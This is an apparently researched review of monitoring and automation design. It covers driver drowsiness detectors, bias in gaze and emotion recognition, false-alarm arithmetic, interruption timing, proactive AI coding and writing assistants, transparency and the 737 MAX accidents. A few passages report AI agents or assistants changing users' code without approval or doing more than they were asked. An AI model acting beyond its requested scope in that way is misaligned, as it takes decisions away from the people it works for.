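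Heart monitoring uses changes in the time between beats. In *Tracking Vigilance While Driving*, Duverger, Moser and colleagues (2026) measured the gaps between heartbeats, discarded implausible ones, and calculated how the rest varied over five-minute stretches, with a new stretch starting every 30 seconds. They then trained models to label each stretch "rested" or "tired". A driver can fall asleep in much less than five minutes, so this method is better suited to detecting gradual fatigue than a sudden lapse.

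Brain monitors use electrodes on the scalp. *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Jang, Han and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of people steering a simulated car that drifted out of its lane at random moments. The model received the three seconds of brain activity before each drift. The researchers labelled the driver drowsy if reactions to that drift and to other recent ones took more than 2.5 times as long as when the driver was alert.

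Most drowsiness monitors in cars have inferred fatigue from how the car is driven rather than from measurements of the driver's body. According to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, the first system in a production car, from Volvo, used a forward-facing camera to track the car's position in its lane. Many later systems have looked for steering patterns typical of fatigue, often combining these with journey length and time of day. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) describes one such pattern, in which the driver makes fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones. The regulation sets the rules for the drowsiness warnings that the EU requires in new vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), United Nations regulators adopted a version of it in March 2026.

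### Accuracy on people the system has not met

A car's monitor will usually have to assess a driver who was not in its training data. Ajayi and colleagues simulated this by training their models on three drivers and testing them on a fourth, repeating the process until each of the four had been the test driver. They describe the resulting accuracy as modest and caution against considering the system ready for use. *Real-Time Drivers' Drowsiness Detection and Analysis through Deep Learning* (2025) reports 99.6% accuracy on the same collection of videos.

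Differences in method could explain some of that gap, but Ajayi and colleagues point out that many of the field's high scores come from video collections divided by frame, so frames of the same driver end up in both the training and test data. A model can then score well partly by learning what each driver looks like. Their own estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only four drivers.

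Heart and brain monitors have done better on people whose data wasn't used to train them, though in easier tests. Duverger and colleagues kept 12 healthy adults awake for 30 hours and had them drive a simulator every two hours. All of their models averaged over 85% accuracy on people left out of training. But the researchers compared only the first drive, after a full night's sleep, with the last, after at least 22 hours awake. They left out the drives in between, when alertness was changing and a useful monitor would have to issue its first warning.

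Jang and colleagues tested their system on each of 11 people after training it on the other ten. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of drowsy episodes the system detects with the share of its drowsy labels that are correct. The best model that didn't adjust to the new person averaged 67%. Their system, which kept adjusting as new brain signals arrived, averaged 82%, but its scores for individuals ranged from 28% to 96%. Six of the seven existing adjustment methods they tried did worse than making no adjustment.

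The European rule allows manufacturers to demonstrate performance either on average or for 95% of test participants. The Commission prefers the second option because an average can hide the system's failures for some people. But it requires a minimum of only ten participants and acknowledges the "relative immaturity of existing technologies".

Published results for systems based on driving patterns are also hard to reproduce. *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2025) reran four methods on the same open data, and several results differed significantly from those originally published. The best method was 88% accurate.

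Researchers also don't have a direct measure of drowsiness to check their systems against. Duverger and colleagues defined it by time awake, and Jang and colleagues defined it by slow reactions. The European rule uses a scale on which people rate their own sleepiness. These measures don't always agree. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) found that bodily signs also differ with the cause of drowsiness, so a system trained on sleep-deprived people may miss drowsiness in someone worn out by physical work.

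### Gaze and differences between groups

A gaze monitor estimates where a person is looking, usually as two angles calculated from a picture of the face. It can then check whether a driver has looked away from the road for too long. Judging whether the driver is paying attention requires a further inference, because a driver can look straight ahead while thinking about something else.

Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, compared the errors of five gaze models across groups of people. They trained the models on a dataset with about nine times as many images of people labelled Caucasian as of people labelled Afro-American. On this dataset, every model's errors differed most between these two groups. Differences between men and women were generally smaller. Giving under-represented groups more weight in training, a common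 remedy, helped only a little.

The statistical tests treated every video frame as a separate observation, which overstates the certainty of the results because frames of the same person are similar. But all five models showed the same pattern, so the difference is probably real. A few extra degrees of error may not affect a monitor that only checks whether a driver is facing forwards, but could affect one that has to tell a glance at the mirror from a glance at a phone.

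### Faces and feelings

A driver whose eyes are closed can't see the road, so a monitor that detects this is useful even if it misidentifies the cause. A scowl doesn't directly affect driving, so a monitor that reacts to one is useful only if the scowl reveals what the driver feels.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence linking facial expressions to anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that the link is weak and varies with the culture, the situation and the person. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. A monitor that treated scowling as anger would therefore miss most angry people, and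 it would also flag some people who were only concentrating.

Later work supports both parts of this conclusion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. Reading the scenario also changed which emotion viewers saw in a face. Actors' poses may differ from spontaneous expressions, but *Faking It Isn’t Making It* (2025), which argues for studying spontaneous expressions, also describes the link between facial expressions and emotions as weak and variable.

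The best evidence for reading emotion from faces comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan. The reactions predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people said they felt, and similar facial movements went with similar feelings across cultures. Faces therefore carry more information about emotion than the six standard expressions suggest. But the study also found "massive individual differences" in what people felt, so a pattern that holds across thousands of reactions can still be a poor guide to what one pilot or surgeon is feeling at a particular moment.

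Emotion monitors may also work less well for some groups. *TrustSkin* (2025) attributes bias in these systems to unbalanced training data and flaws in their design. It adds that earlier research on their fairness had not explicitly addressed skin tone. (The law on emotion inference and driver cameras is a separate matter.)

### Why most warnings can be wrong

Even a system that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false warnings if the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose a driver is drowsy in 1% of minutes. The monitor catches 90% of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others. Over 10,000 minutes, the expected results are:

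| | Drowsy | Alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No warning | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 warnings, or 15.4%, are correct. An alert driver would hear about three false alarms an hour. In general, if p is the share of minutes in which the driver is drowsy, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f its false alarm rate, the share of warnings that are correct is

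ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how useful a drowsiness monitor is. The monitor is right in about 95% of minutes, while a device that never gave a warning would be right in 99%. Yet a warning from the monitor raises the probability of drowsiness from 1% to 15.4%, and the absence of a warning lowers it to about 0.1%.

Even if the monitor caught every drowsy minute, the share of its warnings that are correct would hardly change, rising only to 16.8%. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half the warnings to be correct. Using the monitor when drowsiness is more common would also help. On a night drive where the driver is drowsy in 10% of minutes, two-thirds of the original monitor's warnings would be correct.

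By the same formula, if the false alarm rate were 10% for drivers with a certain eye shape, only 8.3% of their warnings would be correct. These drivers would hear about twice as many false alarms as others and would have good reason to trust the monitor less.

Laboratory results can understate the share of drowsy labels that are wrong in ordinary driving. Jang and colleagues excluded sessions with fewer than 50 alert or 50 drowsy examples, which is sensible for training a model but makes drowsiness much more common in the data than on most drives. About 80% of their system's drowsy labels were correct, but that share would probably be far lower on an ordinary daytime drive.

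Designers can combine several signals, as in some systems described in *Sensing Technologies and Physiological Parameters for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection*. This helps most when the signals fail for different reasons. For example, sunglasses could disrupt a camera's estimates of both eyelid closure and gaze, but they wouldn't affect a steering sensor.

A probability of 15.4% may be high enough for a warning that the driver can ignore, but it is too low for the earlier example, in which a car should pull over by itself only if the driver is more than 20% likely to need it.

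### Letting the machine reassign tasks

In adaptive automation, the machine reassigns tasks between itself and the person, often because it has inferred something about the person's state. In adaptable automation, the person reassigns them. For example, an adaptive car might take over the steering when it estimates that the driver is overloaded, while an adaptable car would wait for the driver to press a button.

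An adaptive system needs to identify what is wrong with the user, not just detect a problem. Taking over the steering could relieve an overloaded driver but make a drowsy one sleepier by leaving them less to do. Wiener and Curry associated highly automated cockpits with boredom, and the drivers in Jang's data became drowsy while doing little except keeping a car in its lane. Overload and drowsiness can both slow a driver's reactions, so a system that measured only reaction time could apply the wrong remedy.

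Reassigning a task also changes the workload estimate that the system relies on. If the system takes over a task because the user's workload is high, the workload falls, and the system may then return the task, which raises the workload and repeats the cycle. Designers can prevent this by requiring a high workload estimate before the system takes a task and a much lower one before it gives the task back.

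Car safety testers now assess a mild form of adaptive automation. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2024), a draft from the European car safety rating programme, describes a "high sensitivity mode" in which safety systems warn or intervene earlier to compensate for the driver's state. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), testers measure when lane support activates for an attentive driver and for an inattentive one, and record the difference.

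This is a sensible use of an uncertain estimate, because if the monitor is wrong, an attentive driver gets lane support slightly early and still steers.

### Choosing roles in chess

Adaptable automation avoids errors in inferring a person's state, but it requires people to know when to change roles. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, studied these choices in a form of chess that splits each move between two roles. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" chooses a move with a piece of that type. Twenty-one club players each played a full game with an AI partner and chose a role on every turn. The partner imitated intermediate human play, including mistakes, but the players didn't know how strong it was.

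Over 1,167 moves, the players chose the hand 609 times and the brain 558 times. They changed roles on 405 moves. In interviews, they gave several reasons:

- **Effort.** Some became the hand when they faced too many options, so that the AI would narrow them down. One described thinking, "why don't you make a choice for me".
- **Risk.** Others became the brain to protect a valuable piece, because naming the piece limited the damage the AI could do.
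- **The AI's ability.** A few bad moves could change a player's approach. One traced a shift towards restricting the AI to an early move that lost a knight, and another became convinced that the AI was playing badly on purpose.
- **Testing.** Some chose a role on an easy turn to find out whether the AI would spot the obvious move.
- **Time.** One player found that the brain role required "double thinking", about both the piece and what the AI would do with it, and gave it up when time was short.

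The difficulty that players described didn't match the researchers' score for how critical a position was. That score was not significantly different before turns on which players changed roles, so a system that judged workload only from the state of the game would have missed much of what players said mattered to them.

Players also made worse moves after changing roles, with an expected loss about 29% higher as measured by a strong chess program. Changing roles may have distracted them, or they may have changed roles because they were already struggling. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. It also had no version in which the AI assigned the roles, so it doesn't show whether that works better than letting players choose.

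The researchers then used their model to predict role changes in players who were not in its training data. About half of the changes it predicted were real, compared with the 39% expected from guessing. Its precision score across all thresholds was 0.56, against 0.39 for guessing. Most of the predictive information came from the board position, since a model that used only the position scored 0.51.

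Players' gaze was more scattered before they changed roles. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation from turn to turn, and a model using only gaze and timing did no better than chance at distinguishing turns before a role change from other turns. A facial estimate of surprise didn't differ significantly before role changes. Nargund and colleagues are more hopeful about gaze, but they recommend using such predictions to offer a change of role and leaving the choice to the user. That is much safer than changing the role automatically when predictions are this weak.

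### Who should start the change

The chess players were presumably fit to choose their roles, even if they sometimes chose badly, but a tired driver may misjudge whether they can still drive. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* found that objective ratings were more sensitive to drowsiness than people's own ratings. Duverger's participants did rate themselves significantly drowsier after a night without sleep, which suggests that people notice large changes. The danger is more likely that they miss smaller changes, or know they are tired but underestimate the effects.

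The European rule illustrates the second problem. A car must warn the driver at level 8 of 9 on the sleepiness scale ("Sleepy, some effort to keep awake") and may do so at level 7. Drivers at level 8 probably know they are sleepy. The warning may still help if they have wrongly decided they can drive safely for another hour, but asking them whether they feel fit to continue would encourage the same mistake.

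One reasonable arrangement applies different rules to giving help and returning control. A person who asks for help should get it if the machine can do the task safely, because the person may know about an illness or a distraction that no sensor has detected. The machine should be able to offer help and make small changes, such as starting lane support earlier, but it should take over completely only with stronger evidence than a single drowsiness estimate.

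It could get that evidence by prompting the driver to respond. If 80% of drowsy drivers and 5% of alert ones failed to answer (invented figures), 72 of the 90 correct warnings in the earlier example and about 25 of the 495 false ones would go unanswered. The probability that a driver who didn't answer was drowsy would be about 74%, up from 15.4% based on the warning alone. But the prompt also interrupts the driver, who may have a good reason to ignore it in heavy traffic.

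Returning control is harder, because a driver may insist that they are fine whether they have just woken up or were never asleep. The car could wait for a short period of steady attention before it gives back the steering. That would delay an alert driver a little, but an immediate return could put a half-asleep driver in charge at motorway speed.

People can also choose the rules while they are rested, much as an F-22 pilot sets the altitude for an automatic recovery before needing it. A driver could decide before a night journey that the car should stop at the next safe place after two unanswered prompts. The driver would then make that decision while alert, rather than later when their judgement may be impaired. This wouldn't make the monitor more accurate, so the car could still stop when the driver is wide awake.

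## When and how the monitor should interrupt

A prompt can help a car tell a drowsy driver from an alert one, but it also takes the alert driver's attention off the road, and distractions like this can be deadly. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit who were partway through their preflight checklist when an air traffic controller called with new taxiing instructions and a warning of possible windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The crew never went back to the checklist. They took off with the flaps in the wrong position, mistook the trouble that followed for windshear, and crashed.

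This is the Detroit accident that Billings cited as a miss, because the system that should have warned the crew about the flaps didn't work. The crew also got an interruption they didn't need.

### What an interruption costs

The most obvious drawback of interrupting is lost time. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites estimates that programmers need 10–15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30–60 minutes when working on a program's overall design or its security. An alert that takes five seconds to read can therefore delay the user for much longer, at least in work that requires keeping many details in mind.

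People can also make mistakes when they return to what they were doing. Studies that McFarlane reviews found that interruptions often slowed people down at first and sometimes led to errors. There is weak evidence that an interruption does more harm when it resembles the main task. This is a problem for a monitor, because an alert about a decision is bound to resemble the decision. In one study, though, interruptions improved performance on simple tasks and worsened it on demanding ones, so an alert that helps a bored supervisor might distract a busy surgeon.

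An interruption can also make the user reconsider a decision at a bad moment. The false stall warning at Denver made the pilots decide again whether to take off just as the DC-9 was about to leave the ground. A few minutes earlier, the same false alarm would probably have only delayed the flight.

### When a warning is worth the disturbance

Eric Horvitz proposed in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) that software should act unasked only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than doing nothing. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. Acting is worthwhile when that probability is above C / (C + B), the same threshold as for takeover, where B is now what the user gains from wanted help and C is what they lose from unwanted help.

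LookOut did nothing when the probability that the user wanted help was low, asked whether they wanted an appointment when it was higher, and drafted one when it was higher still. It needed less evidence to ask than to draft because a needless question bothers the user less than a needless appointment. If the user didn't answer, it withdrew after a delay that depended on the same probability.

Suppose that a needed drowsiness warning prevents 20 units of harm and a needless one causes 1 unit (invented figures). Warning the driver is then worthwhile if the chance that the warning is needed exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%. The monitor in the earlier example is right in 15.4% of its warnings, which is well above this threshold but below the 20% required for pulling over by itself. Of its 585 warnings, the 90 correct ones prevent 1,800 units of harm and the 495 false ones cause 495. If the car pulled over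 every time instead, it would prevent 9,000 units and cause 12,375, using the earlier figures of 100 for a crash and 25 for a needless stop.

### How false alarms wear out a warning

This calculation assumes that the driver responds to the last warning as readily as to the first. In practice, people respond less to alarms after hearing many false ones, an effect called alarm fatigue. It explains why pilots came to doubt ground proximity warnings and why clinicians dismiss alerts out of habit.

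Alarm fatigue raises C, because a false alarm also weakens later warnings. Suppose each false alarm makes the driver one percentage point less likely to heed each of the next ten needed warnings. Heeding a needed warning is worth 20, so each false alarm reduces the expected value of later warnings by 10 × 0.01 × 20 = 2. This raises C from 1 to 3 and the threshold to 3/23, or 13%, which the monitor still narrowly passes.

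Alarm fatigue also lowers B. If the driver heeds only half of the needed warnings, each is worth 10 on average, and the threshold becomes 3/13, or 23%. The monitor now fails the test, even though its sensors are as accurate as before. A designer who judges each alert separately will miss this, because no single false alarm does much harm.

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 65 student programmers used an AI assistant that offered suggestions unasked. One version waited at least 20 seconds after its last suggestion and offered three at a time, while a "persistent" version waited 5 seconds and offered five. Of the students who used the first version, 90% preferred it to an ordinary chat assistant that only answered questions, compared with 47% for the persistent version.

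Students with the persistent version opened more suggestions per task (9.5, against 6.4) but copied fewer into their code (2.1, against 3.1), so they were apparently interrupted more and helped less. Neither difference was statistically significant, though. The researchers had also removed some of the instructions that guided the persistent version, so its suggestions may have been worse as well as more frequent.

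### Choosing the moment

A warning that is worth giving may still be worth delaying. McFarlane compared four ways of deciding when an interruption reaches a person. His example is an operator who is steering a drone while eight software agents look out for anything that might affect its mission:

- Immediate: an agent with news makes the operator stop and deal with it at once.
- Negotiated: the agent announces that it has something, and the operator decides when to look, or whether to look at all.
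- Mediated: the agent goes through another program, which judges when the operator can be disturbed.
- Scheduled: agents may interrupt only at set times, such as every 15 minutes.

In *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, McFarlane (1998) tested these methods on 36 people, 18 men and 18 women. They played a computer game that was repeatedly interrupted by a second task, matching items, and the experiment measured each person repeatedly. Negotiation was the best method overall, but immediate interruption was best when small differences in how quickly people dealt with the interruption were critical.

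This suggests that a monitor should normally let the user choose when to read an alert, and interrupt immediately only when seconds matter. Negotiation also takes effort, because the user has to notice the announcement and decide what to do about it, and some people in earlier research preferred an immediate interruption for that reason. Kolbeinsson (2017), who studied assembly workers, points out that much of this research used contrived tasks, often with the main task and the interruption on the same screen. A driver or a surgeon can't look at a waiting message as easily as someone playing a computer game.

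In mediation, the machine chooses when to interrupt so that the user doesn't have to manage interruptions. *A framework for context-sensitive coordination of human interruptions in human-computer interaction* reports that computer-mediated timing significantly shortened the time people took to resume their main task. But McFarlane notes that someone has to supervise the mediator. If the mediator relies on estimates of workload or attention, errors in those estimates will also affect its timing, and it may hold back an urgent alert because it wrongly classifies the user as busy.

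A simpler approach is to wait for a natural break. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Iqbal, Bailey and others which found that interruptions between tasks or subtasks disturb people less. The monitor then needs to detect only the end of a step, which is often easier than estimating someone's workload.

Whether to wait depends on how soon the break will come. Let S be the disturbance that waiting saves, and q the chance that the warning will be too late by then. If the warning is needed with probability p, waiting is better when

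S > q × p × B.

For example, if S is 3, p is 50% and B is 20, the monitor should wait as long as the chance of being too late is below 30%. A spelling checker can nearly always wait, but a ground proximity warning almost never can, because the aircraft may hit the ground before the crew reaches a convenient stopping point.

### AI assistants that speak up unasked

Since 2025, several studies have tested these ideas on AI assistants that watch someone program or write and offer help unprompted. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional programmers for five working days. The assistant could offer to improve their code at three moments. The programmers took up 52% of the offers made just after they committed a change (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history), 46% of those made after they gave the AI a vague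 instruction, and 31% of those made after they rejected one of the AI's edits. They actively dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a rejected edit, and one programmer said these felt "like advertisement".

This fits the research on natural breaks, but the offers differed in content as well as timing. After a commit, the assistant offered to review finished work, whereas after the programmer rejected an edit, it offered to try again.

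A pause is a much less reliable sign of a break. The assistant in *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) was designed to offer help when a programmer stopped typing, on the theory that an idle person has attention to spare. Participants said they were often thinking hard at those moments. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, writers ignored 64% of the offers that came after a pause, but only 35% of those that came after they selected a piece of text.

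Small changes in the delay before a suggestion appears may matter. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) studied nine programmers over two months. They accepted 4.9% of code suggestions with no delay, about 15% with a fixed delay, and 18.6% when the software adjusted the delay based on how many suggestions they had recently accepted. The adjusted delays were between 0.8 and 1.6 seconds. The share of suggestions that programmers rejected without reading fell from 8.3% to 0.36%. The three arrangements ran one after another, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

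#### Speed and quality

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, students passed 12–18% more test cases with the assistants that spoke up unprompted than with the ordinary chat assistant. The persistent version gave a gain of about 12% even though most students didn't prefer it, so an annoying assistant can still be useful. However, unlike the chat assistant, the unprompted assistants could see the students' code, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from speaking up unasked and how much from knowing what the student was working on.

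Pu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same AI model to all 18 participants, who were computer science students. Each student used three versions of the assistant, one that only responded to requests and two that also sent messages and edited code without being asked. The students said the unprompted versions made them more efficient, and they spent about 19 seconds making sense of each response with those versions, compared with 34.5 seconds with the request-only version. But they didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. They also passed all the tests in 50 of 54 attempts, which left little room for any version to improve the quality of their work.

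There is less evidence about results for writing. In *AToM CoWriter*, Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026) asked 11 engineers to write short stories, once with an assistant that offered ideas after a 20-second pause and once with a chat assistant that waited for requests. The engineers felt they could express themselves better with the assistant that offered ideas, and their workload was about the same with both. Nobody outside the study judged whether the stories were better.

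#### Feeling in control

The students in the study by Pu's team used a seven-point scale to rate how disruptive each version was. The version that waited for requests averaged 1.56. A version that acted unprompted averaged 4.61, and one that also showed where the AI was working in the file averaged 3.78, although the difference between these two could be due to chance. Six of the 18 students worried about losing control, and one described "fighting against the AI" over how to plan the program. Four students, including one of those six, said they could still steer the AI.

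But these assistants changed the students' code without waiting for approval, so they took over as well as interrupted. The writing assistants only made offers, and the complaints were milder. Zhang's team gave 16 employees of a software company an assistant that put a small tag beside the text, which faded after 15 seconds unless the writer clicked it. Over a week the writers ignored 58% of 1,100 offers, and several said the assistant was tolerable because they could ignore it. Yoshida and colleagues found no significant drop in the engineers' sense of control or ownership, though with 11 people they could easily have missed one. Still, one engineer who saw unrequested ideas for a story's theme felt that "my territory was invaded".

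*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends that writing assistants help only on request, because unsolicited suggestions make writers feel managed. Its evaluation included only requested suggestions, so it can't show that unsolicited ones are worse. Even with requested suggestions, writers felt less ownership of the text than when they wrote without help.

People can also feel in control when they are not. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people working with an opinionated AI were confident that the writing was theirs, and suggests that this confidence may have hidden the AI's influence over which ideas they considered. Users' reports of lost control are therefore good evidence that an assistant is unpleasant, but weaker evidence about who is making the decisions.

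### When silence removes a choice

Some of these complaints suggest that every interruption takes a little authority from the user. An interruption does take control of the user's attention, and someone who can't mute a stream of trivial alerts has lost something even if every decision remains theirs. But the user can lose more when an alert comes too late, because they may have fewer options left. Had the crew bound for Miami missed their typing error, the flight computer would probably not have alerted them until they were short of fuel, when they would have had far fewer places to go. An earlier alert would have interrupted them but left them free to choose.

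People who work with AI agents also seem to want to hear about a decision before it is too late to change it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed programmers who hand whole tasks to an AI. Those who had stepped in because the AI changed more than they had asked were more likely than others to want it to check with them when it departed from the plan. Here the person is monitoring the AI, not the other way round, but the reason for wanting the interruption is the same. One of the writers in Zhang's study complained about an assistant that had stayed quiet: "Oh, come on. That was a good time for one to like pop in."

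The monitor can respect both the user's attention and their choices if it waits for a natural break but interrupts sooner when waiting would leave them too little time to understand the alert, consider it and act before the harm becomes unavoidable. Before some crashes, the early ground proximity system sounded too late for pilots to check the alert, so although it was meant to be advisory, they could not judge whether to follow it.

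The best time to alert a programmer may be wrong for a doctor. An alert after a commit works partly because the programmer can still undo the change. The equivalent moment for a doctor is after choosing a drug but before issuing the prescription. By then the doctor has made their own judgement, which an earlier alert might have swayed, and the patient hasn't taken anything.

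## What the monitor must tell the person it watches

An alert that arrives at the right moment can still fail if the user doesn't know what set it off or what the machine will do next. Suppose an operator is supervising three delivery drones at four in the morning, and a camera-based monitor can take a drone away from them if they seem too drowsy. The operator is meant to have the final say, but they need to know several things to use it:

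| What the operator needs to know | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Whether the monitor is working | They rely on a check that nothing is making |
| What it senses | They can't tell when a reading is bad, for example because of glare on their glasses |
| What it infers | They can't correct a mistaken judgement about them |
| How sure it is | They can't weigh its judgement against their own |
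| What it will do next | It acts before they have prepared or objected |
| How to stop it | They have the right to overrule it but can't use that right |

Billings's principle that each part of a system should know what the others intend covers only some of this list. (What the law requires people to be told is a separate question.)

### Facts about the machine and judgements about the person

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, divides the information an autonomous system should disclose into two kinds. "Robot-to-human" information describes the machine, including its purpose, its current task, how it reaches decisions and what it has detected around it. "Robot-of-human" information describes the machine's model of the person, such as how tired or overloaded it estimates they are and which tasks it treats as theirs.

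In Lyons's example of the first kind, a search-and-rescue drone hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who knows that the drone is checking a victim for signs of life can leave it alone, but one who believes it is flying back to base will suspect a fault.

A message to the tired operator could contain both kinds:

> The eye camera is working, but the pulse sensor is disconnected. Your eyes have been closing for longer than usual since 3:50. You may be drowsy, though about half of these warnings are false. In 30 seconds, drone 2 will stop and hover. You will keep control of drones 1 and 3. You can press the green button to keep control of all three.

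The sensors' state, the false-alarm rate, the planned hover and the button are facts about the machine, while the eye closures, the possible drowsiness and the division of the drones are part of its model of the operator. The message also separates the measurement from the inference, so an operator with dry eyes can accept that their eyes have been closing but deny that they are drowsy.

Lyons argues that if a robot may override a person's instruction, the person should understand beforehand that it can, and why and when it might. No one should have to learn this in thirty seconds during a night shift, so Lyons treats training as a second way to disclose information, alongside the display.

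### Mode confusion

Automated systems often have several modes, and the same command can have different effects in each. This can lead to mode confusion, in which a person misjudges what the automation is doing. For example, pushing a stick might make drone 2 climb when the operator is in control but do nothing once the monitor has taken over. An operator who hasn't noticed the takeover might conclude that the drone is broken.

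In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) drew on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports to explain why automation surprises airline pilots. Surprises were most likely when the automation acted without an immediate instruction, pilots had gaps in their understanding of it, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing. A monitor that can take over is designed to act without an immediate instruction, so its designers have to work on the person's understanding of the monitor and the feedback it gives.

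Crews generally discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, such as flying past the point where it should have started to descend, and by then they sometimes had too little time to recover. The cockpit displays did show the current mode, but as one pilot told the researchers, "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it." Woods and Sarter distinguish available data from observable data, which takes little work to interpret. Telling pilots to watch the mode display more closely generally didn't work. Woods and Sarter instead recommend displays that highlight changes, show what should happen next and make anything abnormal visible at a glance. By this standard, a small icon showing that a drowsiness monitor is active would hardly count as telling the user.

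Automation can also hide a growing problem by compensating for it. If ice builds up on a wing, an autopilot may counteract the effect until it nears the limit of what it can correct, leaving the crew to take over late and unprepared. A human pilot would probably mention that the aircraft was getting harder to fly. Adaptive automation could similarly hide an operator's fatigue by quietly taking over more and more of their work, so the operator would feel that they were coping well.

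### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents show how automatic intervention can defeat a crew. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing intended it to make the MAX handle like an earlier 737. MCAS monitored the aircraft rather than the pilots, but it acted without their approval. The crew of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, didn't know the system existed.

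In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain why the aircraft's behaviour would have seemed unpredictable. A pilot could pull back on the control column to stop the autopilot from wrongly moving the stabilizer to push the nose down, but this didn't stop MCAS from doing the same, because the design disabled the switch in the column while MCAS was active. A pilot who couldn't tell which system was moving the stabilizer couldn't predict whether pulling back would help. Barshi and colleagues classify this as a mode error.

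On the Lion Air flight, a sensor on the left side gave false readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The captain's control column began to shake during takeoff, falsely warning of an imminent stall. Other alerts showed that the readings on the two sides disagreed, but the crew had to work out which side was right.

Retracting the flaps then armed MCAS, which began pushing the nose down. The captain ordered the flaps partly out again, and if they had stayed out, the aircraft could have landed safely. But the crew retracted them, presumably because they didn't know the flaps had anything to do with the problem. The captain countered 21 activations of MCAS, using a thumb switch to move the stabilizer back, but didn't mention this to the first officer. When the first officer took over, he didn't use the switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

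The crew had control of the flaps throughout, which gave them an effective way to stop MCAS. They even used it briefly, but they didn't know what it did.

The second accident suggests that telling pilots in advance isn't enough. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, supposedly knew about MCAS and had been reminded how to disable it. But a pilot can know that a system exists and still fail to recognise, amid alarms and fear, that it is moving the controls. Barshi and colleagues suggest that a conspicuous display of the mode, an alert or better training could help pilots recognise this.

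### Experiments on transparency

Most transparency experiments use machines that give advice, so they provide better evidence about disclosing a machine's reasoning than about disclosing its judgement of the user. Many use a model of transparency that Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. It is based on situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. At the first of the model's three levels, the machine shows its goals and intentions. The second level adds its reasoning, and the third adds the outcomes it predicts.

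In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked people to direct a group of unmanned vehicles with software that recommended a main plan and a backup. Each person completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. Outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the recommendation wrong in three of every eight missions. People performed better and trusted the software more as transparency increased, with no rise in workload or response time.

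A larger experiment found a similar benefit but also a weakness. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 missions in which software recommended one of two vehicles and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display also showed how the software had scored each vehicle. This information made the students more inclined to agree with the software overall. They accepted correct advice more often, made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, even though they could see the mistakes behind it, such as a missing symbol for rain along the route.

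Tatasciore and colleagues also told about half the students whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, meaning it was right 90% or 60% of the time. When confidence was lower, students rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, and overall accuracy did not improve. One explanation is that a student who knew nothing else should have accepted the advice in both cases, since 60% is better than even odds. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice, in which low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Confidence information made those pilots less likely to follow bad advice, though some rejected low-confidence advice that was right.

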